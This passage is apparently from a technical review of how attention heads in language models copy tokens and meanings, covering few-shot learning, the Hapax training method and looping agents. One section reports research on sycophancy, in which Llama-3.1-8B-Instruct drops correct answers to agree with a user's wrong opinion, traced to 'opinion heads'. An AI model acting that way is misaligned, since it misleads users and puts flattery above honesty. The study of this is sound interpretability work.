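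The researchers then asked the models to copy whole sentences with 32 token induction heads removed, about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-2-7B. In one sentence, from a Nabokov novel, the narrator says he has reread his comments on a poet's lines, "not without pleasure", and borrowed light from the poet's "fiery orb". The prompt contained the sentence twice to encourage copying, and the intact model repeated it exactly. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it, keeping the rereading and the borrowed light but changing the word order and omitting "not without pleasure".

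The dual-route model explains this behaviour. Token induction heads reproduce the exact wording, whereas concept induction heads promote a meaning, which can usually be worded in several ways. When the token induction heads have little effect, the model can produce any of those wordings. Llama-3-8B also reworded a short piece of Python code, replacing a loop with a one-line expression that gave the same result.

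The paraphrases weren't always accurate. OLMo-2-7B's output had the narrator rereading the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9B's output added a false statement that the narrator agreed with what he had written. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B produced code equivalent to the original. These are single examples, and Feucht and colleagues didn't measure how often a paraphrase preserved the meaning.

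Saanum and colleagues had already found that some induction heads use the wider context to select where to copy from, and two studies from 2026 are consistent with this. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) measures how the heads that Feucht and colleagues had ranked in Llama-2-7B attend to an item that a later sentence repeats. The heads attended to the earlier mention in the main test sentences but not in the control sentences. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes heads that attend to distant passages of novels and copy whatever followed the current token at one earlier occurrence. When the heads correctly selected a different occurrence from the one selected by a comparison rule, their occurrence usually shared no preceding token with the current text.

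### Separating the meaning from the task

If concept induction heads carry meanings, their output should still work in another language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and another for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They patched the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed which word the model translated but not the language it translated into.

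The choice of language depends more on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When the researchers patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the same word, but into English. Translation needs both the word's meaning and the target language, and removing either kind of head damaged it.

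This second result depended on the languages. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score, by a large margin. Concept and function-vector heads can have different effects even though some heads belong to both groups. Such overlap is central to a dispute over how models learn from examples.

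### Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and then a new case. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tests whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the examples label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and sequences without a pattern, such as "Z E W F", as "Bar". The labels are meaningless, so a model can learn what they stand for only from the examples. Without examples, both models scored about 50 percent, which is chance.

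With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3 percent of these sequences correctly. Crosbie and Shutova then removed the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, and accuracy fell to 59.7 percent. This 31.6-percentage-point drop was the largest on any abstract task at that level of removal. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. When they removed 3 percent of the heads, accuracy fell to 51.5 percent if those were induction heads and 79.7 percent if they were random. InternLM2-20B's accuracy on this task fell less, by 14.7 points after removing 1 percent of heads as induction heads and 1.2 points after removing the same number at random.

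Some of the tasks required more than matching tokens. In one, the model labeled pairs such as a fruit and an animal, and the examples never used the same fruit or animal as the new case. Removing the 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered Llama's accuracy with ten examples from 99.4 to 69.4 percent, while removing random heads lowered it to 98.3 percent. The researchers concluded that induction heads can match by category as well as by exact token. The heads they studied in most detail attended from a fruit to words that had followed other fruits.

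Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only this kind of attention. In Llama, blocking the pattern in 1 percent of the heads did about as much damage as removing them. In InternLM, it often did more. On one letter task, for example, blocking the pattern in 3 percent of the heads lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 57.1 percent, while removing those heads lowered it to 67.5 percent. The few-shot results therefore depend on where these heads attend.

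It is less clear that the heads contribute by copying. Crosbie and Shutova selected them by prefix matching alone and didn't test whether they raised the logit of the attended token. A head that attends to the labels in the examples could be copying a label or working out the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten solved examples and shuffled the answers. In an antonym task, "hot" might be paired with "short", so the examples no longer show the task. They replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

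One study of 12 models compared the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score with the top 2 percent by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. In most models, however, the function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores in an experiment is therefore likely to remove some that also carry information about the task.

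Yin and Steinhardt handled the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads with what they call ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 percent by function-vector score and removed the next head on the list instead. They skipped the top induction heads in the same way when they removed function-vector heads, so heads in both groups stayed in place in both conditions.

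Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With exclusion, this difference mostly disappeared in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size.

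This plausibly explains the earlier result but doesn't fully settle the dispute. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, and Crosbie and Shutova didn't compute function-vector scores, so nobody has shown how many of the ten or so heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed from Llama belonged to both groups. The tasks also differ. In the letter tasks, the answer is always a label already in the prompt, so a model can complete the task by copying it. Copying could also complete the random sequences on which Saanum and colleagues showed that models rely on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt drew on a collection that includes tasks such as naming a country's capital, where the answer usually has to come from the model's own knowledge.

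The two sides also sometimes meant different things by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this fall in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. The difference in measures explains much of Yin and Steinhardt's disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

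### Training a model with less reason to copy

Even if function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in a finished model, they may need induction heads to develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, and the researchers never saw a head change in the other direction. They conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

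Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to this one. Instead of removing heads, they took away most of the reason to form them. Their training method, Hapax, ignores the model's error on any token that induction could have predicted. In symbols, it leaves out the loss at position $j$ whenever an earlier position $i$ has

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j).$$

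In Hapax training, if a document contains `ticket_id 48213` twice, the model gets no learning signal from the second `48213`. It still learns from the second `ticket_id`, because induction could not have predicted that the phrase would recur. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether learning from fewer tokens alone explained the drop, they trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with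 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model.

The Hapax model could still learn tasks that call for a new answer from a few examples. On 34 such tasks, including naming capitals and translating words, it averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. Some of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 percent and the Hapax model rose to 22.1 percent. On three tasks involving whole sentences, the ordinary model's average dropped from 39.2 to 4.7 percent, because much of its earlier score had come from copying answers out of the examples.

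The comparison where the examples do not contain the right answer somewhat favours Hapax, because any answer copied from them is wrong and the Hapax model copies less. It is more telling that both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. The Hapax model also developed function-vector and concept induction heads, and the function-vector heads were still important for its few-shot answers. This counts against the view that models must first suddenly form induction heads.

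The experiment doesn't show that a model can do without induction altogether. In a conference summary of the work, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) reported that one of the Hapax model's 128 heads still had a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. The main results come from one training run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Both models also translated only about 4 to 6 percent of words correctly.

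Hapax also suggests that the sudden improvement Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads formed came mostly from learning to copy. By their measure, the Hapax model got worse during training even as it learned new tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues applied the measure only to tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement.

### A user's opinion without the user's words

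In translation and few-shot tasks, it is fairly easy to see what a model should take from its context. But a model can also pick up something it should ignore. For example, one form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, which language models often do. If a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model answers "B", a copy head could have supplied the letter.

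Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tested this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from the same prompt without the suggestion, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer.

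Two groups of heads had large effects. The group from layer 17 onward retrieved whichever answer the model was about to give, with or without an opinion in the prompt. The other group, several layers earlier, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, so the researchers call these opinion heads. Patching four of them reduced agreement with the user from 100 percent to 13.5 percent. Agreement started at 100 percent because of how the researchers chose the questions.

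To rule out copying, Chen and colleagues replaced the letter with a description. For hydrogen, for example, the user said that the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The descriptions shared no content words with the answers, but the model adopted the wrong answers even more often than when the user gave the letter. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before. These heads therefore respond to which answer the user means, whether the user gives its letter or describes it.

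The researchers also gave every head the two induction tests, prefix matching and copying, on repeated random tokens. They classified the seven of the model's 1,024 heads that scored in the top 5 percent on both tests as induction heads, none of which were among the top ten opinion heads. This count alone is weak evidence, because ten heads chosen at random would include none of the seven about 93 percent of the time. Stronger evidence is that all ten opinion heads had copying scores close to zero and worked when there was no shared word to copy.

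Opinion heads also seem to differ from concept induction heads, though Chen and colleagues didn't measure concept copying scores. A concept head's output keeps its meaning when moved to another prompt, as when the Spanish word for "child" came out in Chinese. To test whether opinion heads do the same, Chen and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about one-fifth as much as moving the later retrieval heads' outputs did. The researchers concluded that an opinion head mostly carries a reference, something like "the option the user prefers", which later layers have to resolve using the rest of the prompt.

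Opinion heads don't account for every kind of agreement. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and some of them seemed to suppress the model's original answer. The researchers also found opinion heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where the effect was spread across more heads, but they compared opinion heads with induction heads only in the Llama model.

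### Rewording a tool result

None of these experiments tested an agent, so their implications for agents are predictions. The models completed word lists, copied sentences, classified examples or answered questions. They didn't call tools, and their prompts contained no results from earlier tool calls.

Suppose a tool returns `ticket 48213, due 6 March, open`, and the agent has to tell a French-speaking customer when the ticket was due. It must translate "due" but leave 48213 unchanged. If the dual-route model applies, concept induction heads would help with the translation and token induction heads would copy the number. Function-vector heads may help keep the reply in French, at least if earlier examples in the transcript set that pattern.

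An agent with a weak token route might write a French sentence that reads well, as the damaged models' paraphrases did, but contains the wrong ticket number. This could happen because a number like 48213 resembles the nonsense tokens in Feucht and colleagues' lists and has no meaning the model could use to recover it. An agent with a weak concept route would copy the number correctly but translate less well. Checking the identifiers in a reply against the tool result would catch the first kind of error but not the second.

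Rewording also doesn't show that an agent has reasoned about a result, since a concept induction head could help translate "due 6 March" into French even if the agent never compared any dates. The agent could also be restating someone else's conclusion. If a user describes a ticket as "long past its deadline", heads similar to the opinion heads might lead the agent to call it overdue even when the tool gives a due date in the future. A search for copied text would miss this, because the reply would share almost no words with the user's message. Chen and colleagues studied only opinions that users stated, and it is unknown whether the same heads would carry a mistaken claim from a tool result into an agent's next action.

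## Why do agents repeat their own earlier actions?

Agents often repeat a tool call that has already given them an answer. A copy head could cause this by copying the earlier call from the agent transcript. But the agent may also have lost track of what it has done, or it may work out the same next step again. Most research on this problem measures what agents do rather than what their heads compute, so it provides only indirect evidence about these explanations.

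### Repeated tool calls

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It could search for an unvisited server and mark a server as visited. The agent made the same search three times and got the coordinates 3,0 each time, because it hadn't marked that server. The agent used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the task came from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls.

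The researchers count a step as a loop if both the call and its result match an earlier step. In symbols, step $t$ is a loop when

$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t,$$

where $a$ is the call, $o$ is the observation it returned and $\kappa$ removes differences in formatting. Reading a file again after editing it doesn't count, because the result is new.

Many harnesses replace an agent's older steps with a summary because long histories take a lot of compute and may not fit into the model's input. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history in the transcript, but in 57.3 percent when the harness summarized older steps at 4,096 tokens. Larger models looped less under the same conditions (42.9 percent for Qwen3-14B and 38.5 percent for Qwen3-32B). Runs with loops also failed more often than runs without them (85 percent against 68 percent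 for Qwen3-8B), though a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

Blocking repeated calls didn't stop the agent from trying to make them. In the summarized runs, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 69.8 percent of tasks. This rate is higher than the loop rate because it counts repeated calls regardless of what they return. Chen and colleagues then added a blocker that refused any repeated call and gave the agent the earlier result instead. The agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3 percent of tasks.

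Training the model brought this down to 13.6 percent. The researchers searched the agent's own runs for loops that it later got out of. From each one they took the transcript $x$ before the looping call, the looping call $y^-$, and the first later action $y^+$ that was neither a loop nor the same call. They trained the model on 8,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one output to another by minimizing

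$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the looping call to the later action.

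After training, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 percent of runs, but its success rate hardly changed (25.9 percent, up from 25.1). The researchers then had the agent choose one action at each of 250 points where it had previously looped. The trained model repeated the looping call 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for the original. It was no more likely to choose the action that had broken the loop. Instead, it often finished early, submitting a final answer 24.0 percent of the time, up from 3.6 percent. These results are weak evidence about why the agent repeated itself, because the training could have weakened copying or changed something else.

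### Deleting the record of a call

Chen and colleagues found that deleting an agent's most recent call from its transcript made the agent more likely to repeat that call. They took 300 transcripts from summarized runs of Qwen3-8B, each ending just before the agent's next action, and made a second version of each without the most recent call and its result. The agent repeated the call 3.3 percent of the time when the call and its result were in the transcript and 48.8 percent of the time when they were not. If the agent repeated calls by copying them from the transcript, the deletion should have made repeats less likely. The agent apparently used the record of the call to tell that the step was done, and without that record it often arrived at the same step again.

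The exact wording of the record mattered little. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3 percent of the time with the original record, 17.6 percent with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 18.9 percent with only the returned value and no mention that the agent had made the call. When the researchers deleted the record, the agent repeated the call 43.3 percent of the time. The reworded records still reduced repetition, which suggests semantic processing, since a head that needed the original tokens would have had nothing to match in those versions.

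These tests don't rule out copying. Deleting the record of a call removes text that a copy head could copy, but it also removes the information that the agent has already made the call. The results show only that the second effect was larger. In about a quarter of the runs where the harness summarized the history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its transcript, and copying could have contributed there. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44 percent of runs with or without summarization, so missing records can't be the main reason for its loops.

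Two attempts to prevent loops without training also failed. The first included a ledger of the agent's past actions in the summary, but the loop rate was 62.7 percent, slightly higher than with an ordinary summary. The second applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. This should have reduced loops if they came from copying tokens, but the loop rate was 65.7 percent. The penalty is crude, though, because it also makes it harder for the agent to write the tool names and brackets that a new call needs.

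### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can affect its later work even when it doesn't repeat an action. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives five-letter words values between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −30, the answer is −18.

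The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Some decline in the share of error-free runs is inevitable, because a model that is right with probability $p$ at every turn gets $t$ turns in a row right with probability $p^t$. At 99 percent accuracy, this falls to one half after about 69 turns. But the models' accuracy on individual turns also declined. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an earlier wrong total can't by itself explain this decline.

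The decline could have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. As they planted more errors in a history of the same length, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect they called self-conditioning.

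Larger models coped better with length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. However, their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed this effect. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

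Asking a model to reason step by step didn't work as well as using a thinking model. Sinha and colleagues suggested two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to complete the task rather than continue the text in front of them. The thinking models also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers, and their transcripts left out the reasoning from previous turns.

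Removing older history can also help models that don't think before answering. Gemma3-12B went longer without a mistake when it was given only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. This method suits the running-total task because the model needs only the latest total. An agent that has to remember which rooms it has searched would lose useful information.

Self-conditioning isn't necessarily copying. A wrong total doesn't have to match any number already in the transcript, so a copy head isn't needed to explain it. Sinha and colleagues compared the effect to in-context learning, with the model picking up the pattern that its answers are often wrong. They also read annotated agent failures on more realistic tasks and estimated that about 48 percent of those on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. The share was about 33 percent for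 WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20 percent for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These estimates include agents that misjudged their own progress as well as agents that repeated themselves.

### Diagonal attention

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, also think that in-context learning causes the problem. They argue that an agent imitates its own earlier responses, even poor ones, as if they were solved examples in a prompt, and they call this tendency conversational inertia. To look for signs of it, they plotted the attention from an agent's current response to its earlier ones. The plots showed diagonal stripes because tokens in the current response attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier responses.

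To measure this diagonal attention, Wan and colleagues ran the model once over the transcript, took the attention weights from its final layer and averaged them over all the heads. For each token in the current response, they added up the weights on tokens at the same position in earlier responses, with a margin of five tokens. They then averaged the result over all tokens in the response. If the margin applies on both sides, the measure is

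$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5}\bar a_{i,(k,j)},$$

where $n$ is the length of the current response and $\bar a_{i,(k,j)}$ is the average attention from its token $i$ to token $j$ of earlier response $k$. For the 20th token of a response, for example, the formula adds up the attention to tokens 15 to 25 of every earlier response.

Averaged over eight test environments, 9 percent of Qwen3-8B's attention went to earlier responses, and about 2 percentage points of that was diagonal. Llama-3.1-8B had less diagonal attention, about 1.5 percent, and also repeated itself less. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, it repeated its previous action 6 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Qwen3-8B. But this compares only two models, which differ in many other ways.

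A maze experiment gives more direct evidence of imitation. The agent always started from the same position, and the researchers gave it one of two invented histories. In the good one it had moved left, left, up and up, and in the bad one right, left, right and left. They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps. When the transcript kept only the last six rounds, each made up of one observation and one response, the agent scored just 3.1 after the bad history. The invented moves dropped out of the transcript after a few steps, but by then the agent had filled it with similar moves of its own.

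### Clipping the history and training against it

If earlier responses trap an agent in a pattern, regularly removing most of them should help. Wan and colleagues tested this with a method they call clipping, in which the harness lets the transcript grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest round. On average, the agent sees about as many rounds as with a fixed window of six, but it regularly starts again with almost no history. In the maze, clipping raised the score after the bad history from 3.1 to 32.8.

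The researchers also trained models to act as though they had a shorter history. At a given point in a task, the model chose one action with its full history and another with only a short one. If the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the action from the short history. They used the same loss as in the DeLoop training, with the short history as $x$, the action chosen from it as $y^+$ and the action chosen from the full history as $y^-$. The method needs no information about which action was better for the task.

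While collecting the pairs, the researchers always executed the action generated from the full history, so the transcripts contained the kind of loop the model had to learn to escape. They sampled pairs only once the two histories differed by at least 20 steps, and they collected 1,000 pairs from each environment.

The eight environments included the maze, ALFWorld, WebShop, TextCraft and games such as Hangman and 2048. The table gives the average scores that Wan and colleagues reported, out of 100. In the summary condition, the harness clipped the history in the same way but added a summary of what it had removed.

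| Model | Full history | Last 6 rounds | Clipped with summary | Clipped | Clipped, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 | – |

Qwen3-8B gained 14.5 points from clipping alone and another 3.6 from training. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from training, which the researchers attribute to its weaker inertia. Training also helped Qwen3-8B when it kept its full history, but it still scored lower (59.0) than the untrained model with a six-round window.

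Clipping also reduced diagonal attention, by about 7 percent, and training reduced it by about 11 percent with a short history and 14.5 percent with a full one. These are relative changes to a small quantity, so an 11 percent fall from the Qwen3-8B average is only about 0.2 percentage points of attention. Training reduced diagonal attention more than attention to earlier responses in general. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to avoid a specific pattern rather than to ignore its history, but they don't claim to have shown that diagonal attention causes poor performance.

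### Does diagonal attention come from copy heads?

Wan and colleagues point to induction heads as a plausible source of the diagonal pattern. However, their measure depends on the positions of tokens, while prefix matching depends on which tokens they are. Suppose an agent writes "go right" after 30 tokens of reasoning in one response and after 50 tokens in the next. At the second "go", an induction head would attend to the earlier "right", but the measure would not count this because that token is about 20 positions off the diagonal. Conversely, if every response follows the same template, a head that tracks the format could attend along the diagonal without matching any tokens.

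Averaging over heads hides more detail. In a layer of 32 heads, an average diagonal attention of 2 percent could mean that every head puts 2 percent of its attention there, or that one specialized head puts 64 percent there and the others none. The researchers also didn't measure whether these heads raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, and they didn't remove any of the heads. Linking the attention pattern to copying would require measuring identified induction heads.

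The improvement in scores doesn't settle the matter either, because clipping removes outdated observations and abandoned plans along with the agent's own responses. The average length of the history doesn't explain the improvement, since clipping beat a window of the same average length by four to five points at each of the four lengths the researchers tried with Qwen3-8B. But both methods delete observations and responses together. A cleaner test would remove or change only the agent's responses.

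The training has a similar weakness. It rewards whatever the model would have done with a short history, so it would discourage any mistake that a long history led to, whether that was copying an earlier action or acting on an old observation.

Long histories sometimes help. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its full history and 52.5 with a six-round window, and it also did better with the full history on WebShop. Qwen3-8B did worse with the full history on ALFWorld, scoring 61.0 compared with 68.2 with the window. An agent looking for an object in a house needs to remember where it has already looked, so the effect of a long history depends on both the value of that information and any harm from imitation.

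The best way to limit an agent's history can differ even between tasks in the same environment. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 50 ALFWorld tasks, with a clipped history of up to 12 rounds and with the six-round window. The clipped history did better by at least 30 percentage points on nine tasks and worse by at least that much on one. In one case where the window worked better, the agent with the clipped history got an unexpected result and appeared to conclude that the task was impossible. It then wrote "exit" repeatedly until the harness cleared its history. The agent may have been copying its earlier "exit", or it may have reached the same wrong conclusion at every step.

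### Noisy observations and fewer loops

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, changed what an agent observed instead of how much it remembered. Their agent had to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that can block one another. It couldn't see which parts blocked which, so it had to find out by trying to move them. The puzzle counted as solved if the agent moved the target part within 20 steps.

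In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 model chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. Over ten trials with each kind of input, o1 solved the puzzle 80 percent of the time, whether it was given camera images or an exact text description of the state. It reached that rate after 11 steps with images but needed 15 with text, even though it misread the outcome of a move about 22 percent of the time with images and only 5 percent with text.

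The researchers suspected that the misreadings were helping. They tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o by reporting the opposite of a move's true outcome with a set probability. The agent solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at nearly three times that when 40 percent of the reports were false. Reports that are right only 60 percent of the time are little better than a coin toss, so the agent is unlikely to have done better by learning more about the puzzle.

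Zenkri and Brock found that an agent repeated itself less when there was some noise in its reports. They defined an action loop as a sequence of at least three moves that occurs more than once in a trial. About 80 percent of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the rate was about 26 percent lower at the best noise level. Conditions with more loops also had lower success rates (correlation −0.69). This is consistent with noise helping the agent by breaking loops, but the noise could also have affected loops and success separately.

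Copying could explain this result. When a move fails, nothing in the lockbox changes, so the next observation is the same as the last one, and an induction head can match the two and copy what followed the first. A false report makes the new text differ from the old, so the match is less close. But an agent that never copied could behave the same way, because it would tend to make the same choice whenever it saw the same state, and a false report would lead it to choose differently. The study used one puzzle and two older models from a single company, and it didn't examine the models' attention heads.

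### Losing track of earlier steps

An agent may also repeat an action because it doesn't recognize that it has already taken it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this kind of recognition in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen, copy the code in capital letters and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its transcript.

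Qwen3-8B's rate of first errors in recognizing duplicates rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second. In the second half, it missed 20 of the 80 duplicates that came 150 steps after the original, even though the original was still in the transcript. It did not get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. An agent that misses distant duplicates could repeat an old search even if no copy head promoted it. The model also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. This error could lead an agent to skip a step that it hadn't taken.

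The model was much more reliable at counting the records, making no errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's earlier answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each new message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

The planted count shows how strongly a model can depend on its own earlier output, but the model had to do more than copy that output, since a false 110 had to be followed by 111. It may have treated its last answer as correct, added one to whatever number came before, or continued a sequence, and Serval notes that the experiment can't show which. The task also required the model to carry the count forward, so relying on the last answer was reasonable.

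If an agent repeats a call because it has forgotten making it, restoring the record to the transcript should reduce the repeats, as it did for Chen and colleagues. If the agent is instead imitating itself, earlier repeats in the transcript should lead to more of them, as they seemed to do in the maze. Which effect occurs may depend on how often the action already appears in the transcript. An agent can tell from one record of a search that the search is done, but a long run of identical searches looks like a pattern to continue. An agent could therefore start a loop because it forgot a step and stay in the loop because it imitates its own responses, though neither experiment tested this.

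## Have induction heads been shown to cause repetition?

The studies of looping agents have not shown whether induction heads contribute to the loops. Other researchers have recorded what particular heads do during repetition, or removed those heads, but not in agents that call tools. Most of their experiments were on a simpler fault, in which a model continuing a text gets stuck repeating the same sentence.

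### Induction heads in conversations between models

The setup in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an agent transcript, because the models kept reading their own earlier output. Three copies of a model talked to one another without a topic or a goal. Each copy received recent messages and some older ones retrieved from memory. The longest runs lasted 1,000 rounds and used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3. The conversations kept adding new words, but their meaning stayed within a narrow range, which the researchers call semantic collapse.

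To measure this, they turned each ten-round block of text into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. The second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. Human discussions on Reddit moved further from their starting point than model discussions of the same topics and length.

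Kong and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked its heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, so their choice of heads didn't depend on the conversations. They then replayed finished transcripts through the model. It predicted each next token, but its predictions didn't change the text.

The researchers searched selected rounds for tokens that had occurred before and had been followed by different tokens. In an invented example, "rhythm" has followed "shared" five times and "silence" has followed it twice. When "shared" occurs again, "rhythm" is the dominant continuation and "silence" is the control. The four highest-ranked heads put 21 percent of their attention on the positions of dominant continuations and 13 percent on matched control positions.

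Over 759 such events, the logit of the dominant continuation was on average 3.92 higher than that of the controls, which makes the continuation about 50 times as probable as a control ($e^{3.92} \approx 50$). It was the model's top prediction in 61.1 percent of the events and among its top ten in 84.1 percent. The model promoted the dominant continuation more strongly in rounds where the heads attended more strongly to it (correlation 0.62).

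These figures show that induction heads are active on this kind of text and that their attention correlates with the model's predictions, but not how much the heads contribute to those predictions. The 3.92 is a difference in the model's final logits, to which every head and feed-forward network contributes. After "thank", for example, a model would favour "you" even if the phrase had never come up in the conversation. The correlation's reported size and p-value also imply that it rests on only about 20 rounds.

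Kong and colleagues do not report ablating the heads, which would have shown whether the preference for the dominant continuation depends on them. They also do not name the models that wrote the replayed transcripts. If other models wrote them, the replay shows how Llama's heads respond to repetitive text but does not test the heads that helped produce it.

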